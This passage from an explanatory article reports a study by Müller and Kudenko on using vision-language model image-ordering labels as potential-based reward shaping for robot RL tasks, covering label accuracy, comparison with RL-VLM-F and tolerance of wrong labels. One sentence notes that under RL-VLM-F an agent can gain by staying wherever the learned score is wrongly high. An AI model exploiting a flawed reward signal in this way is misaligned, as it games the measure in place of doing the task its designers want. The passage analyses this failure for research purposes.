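The upper limit of 0.9 keeps the potential below the goal reward of 1, so reaching a goal that ends the episode still gives a positive net reward after the potential drops to 0. A positive potential also makes the reward for standing still slightly negative, whereas the negative potentials on SimpleCrossing made it positive. Recomputing the stored rewards avoids the mixture of old and new potentials that can create a positive reward cycle.

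Müller and Kudenko tested two fairly small open models, with 16 and 8 billion parameters, and compared their choices with the true order of 100 images per task. Always choosing the same side would be right 49.5% of the time. The larger model was right 48% to 59% of the time on four tasks with doors, drawers, windows and buttons. On each of these tasks, it chose the second image at least 80% of the time, regardless of which image came second. The smaller model was right 60% to 75% of the time on three tasks in a simulated kitchen.

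Even so, agents with these potentials learned faster on all seven tasks than agents with the task reward alone, though only slightly on the two where the labels were no better than chance. On the button task, they also learned faster than agents with a human-designed dense reward.

The most useful comparison is with RL-VLM-F, an earlier method that learns the same kind of score from the same kind of labels but uses it directly as reward. Müller and Kudenko added the task reward to RL-VLM-F to make the comparison fair. It did about as well as the potential-based method on the window and microwave tasks, but interfered with learning a good policy on the button, burner and light switch tasks. Because the agent receives the score itself as reward, it can gain by staying wherever the score is wrongly high. Each method had five runs per task, so small differences between the curves mean little.

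### How wrong the advice can be

To find out how much error the method tolerates, Müller and Kudenko replaced the vision-language model with a program that had access to the true order of the images and gave wrong labels at a chosen rate. They ran the door-opening task 20 times at each rate.

Labels that were right only 60% of the time made learning faster, and more accurate labels helped more. When the labels were usually wrong, the potential led the agent away from the door, and early in training the agent did worse than one with no shaping. But it still learned to open the door, even when every label was wrong. By the end, all the agents with shaping had done better than the agent without it.

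Müller and Kudenko suggest that consistently false advice beat no advice because even a wrong potential makes the agent explore more efficiently, though in the wrong direction. Without shaping, the agent has almost nothing to learn from until it happens to open the door, and in many runs of these tasks it never did.

This tolerance depends on the learner as well as the theorem. The agents used soft actor-critic, which keeps trying varied actions throughout training. The crude Q-learner in the corridor usually got stuck even when the potential favored the correct direction.
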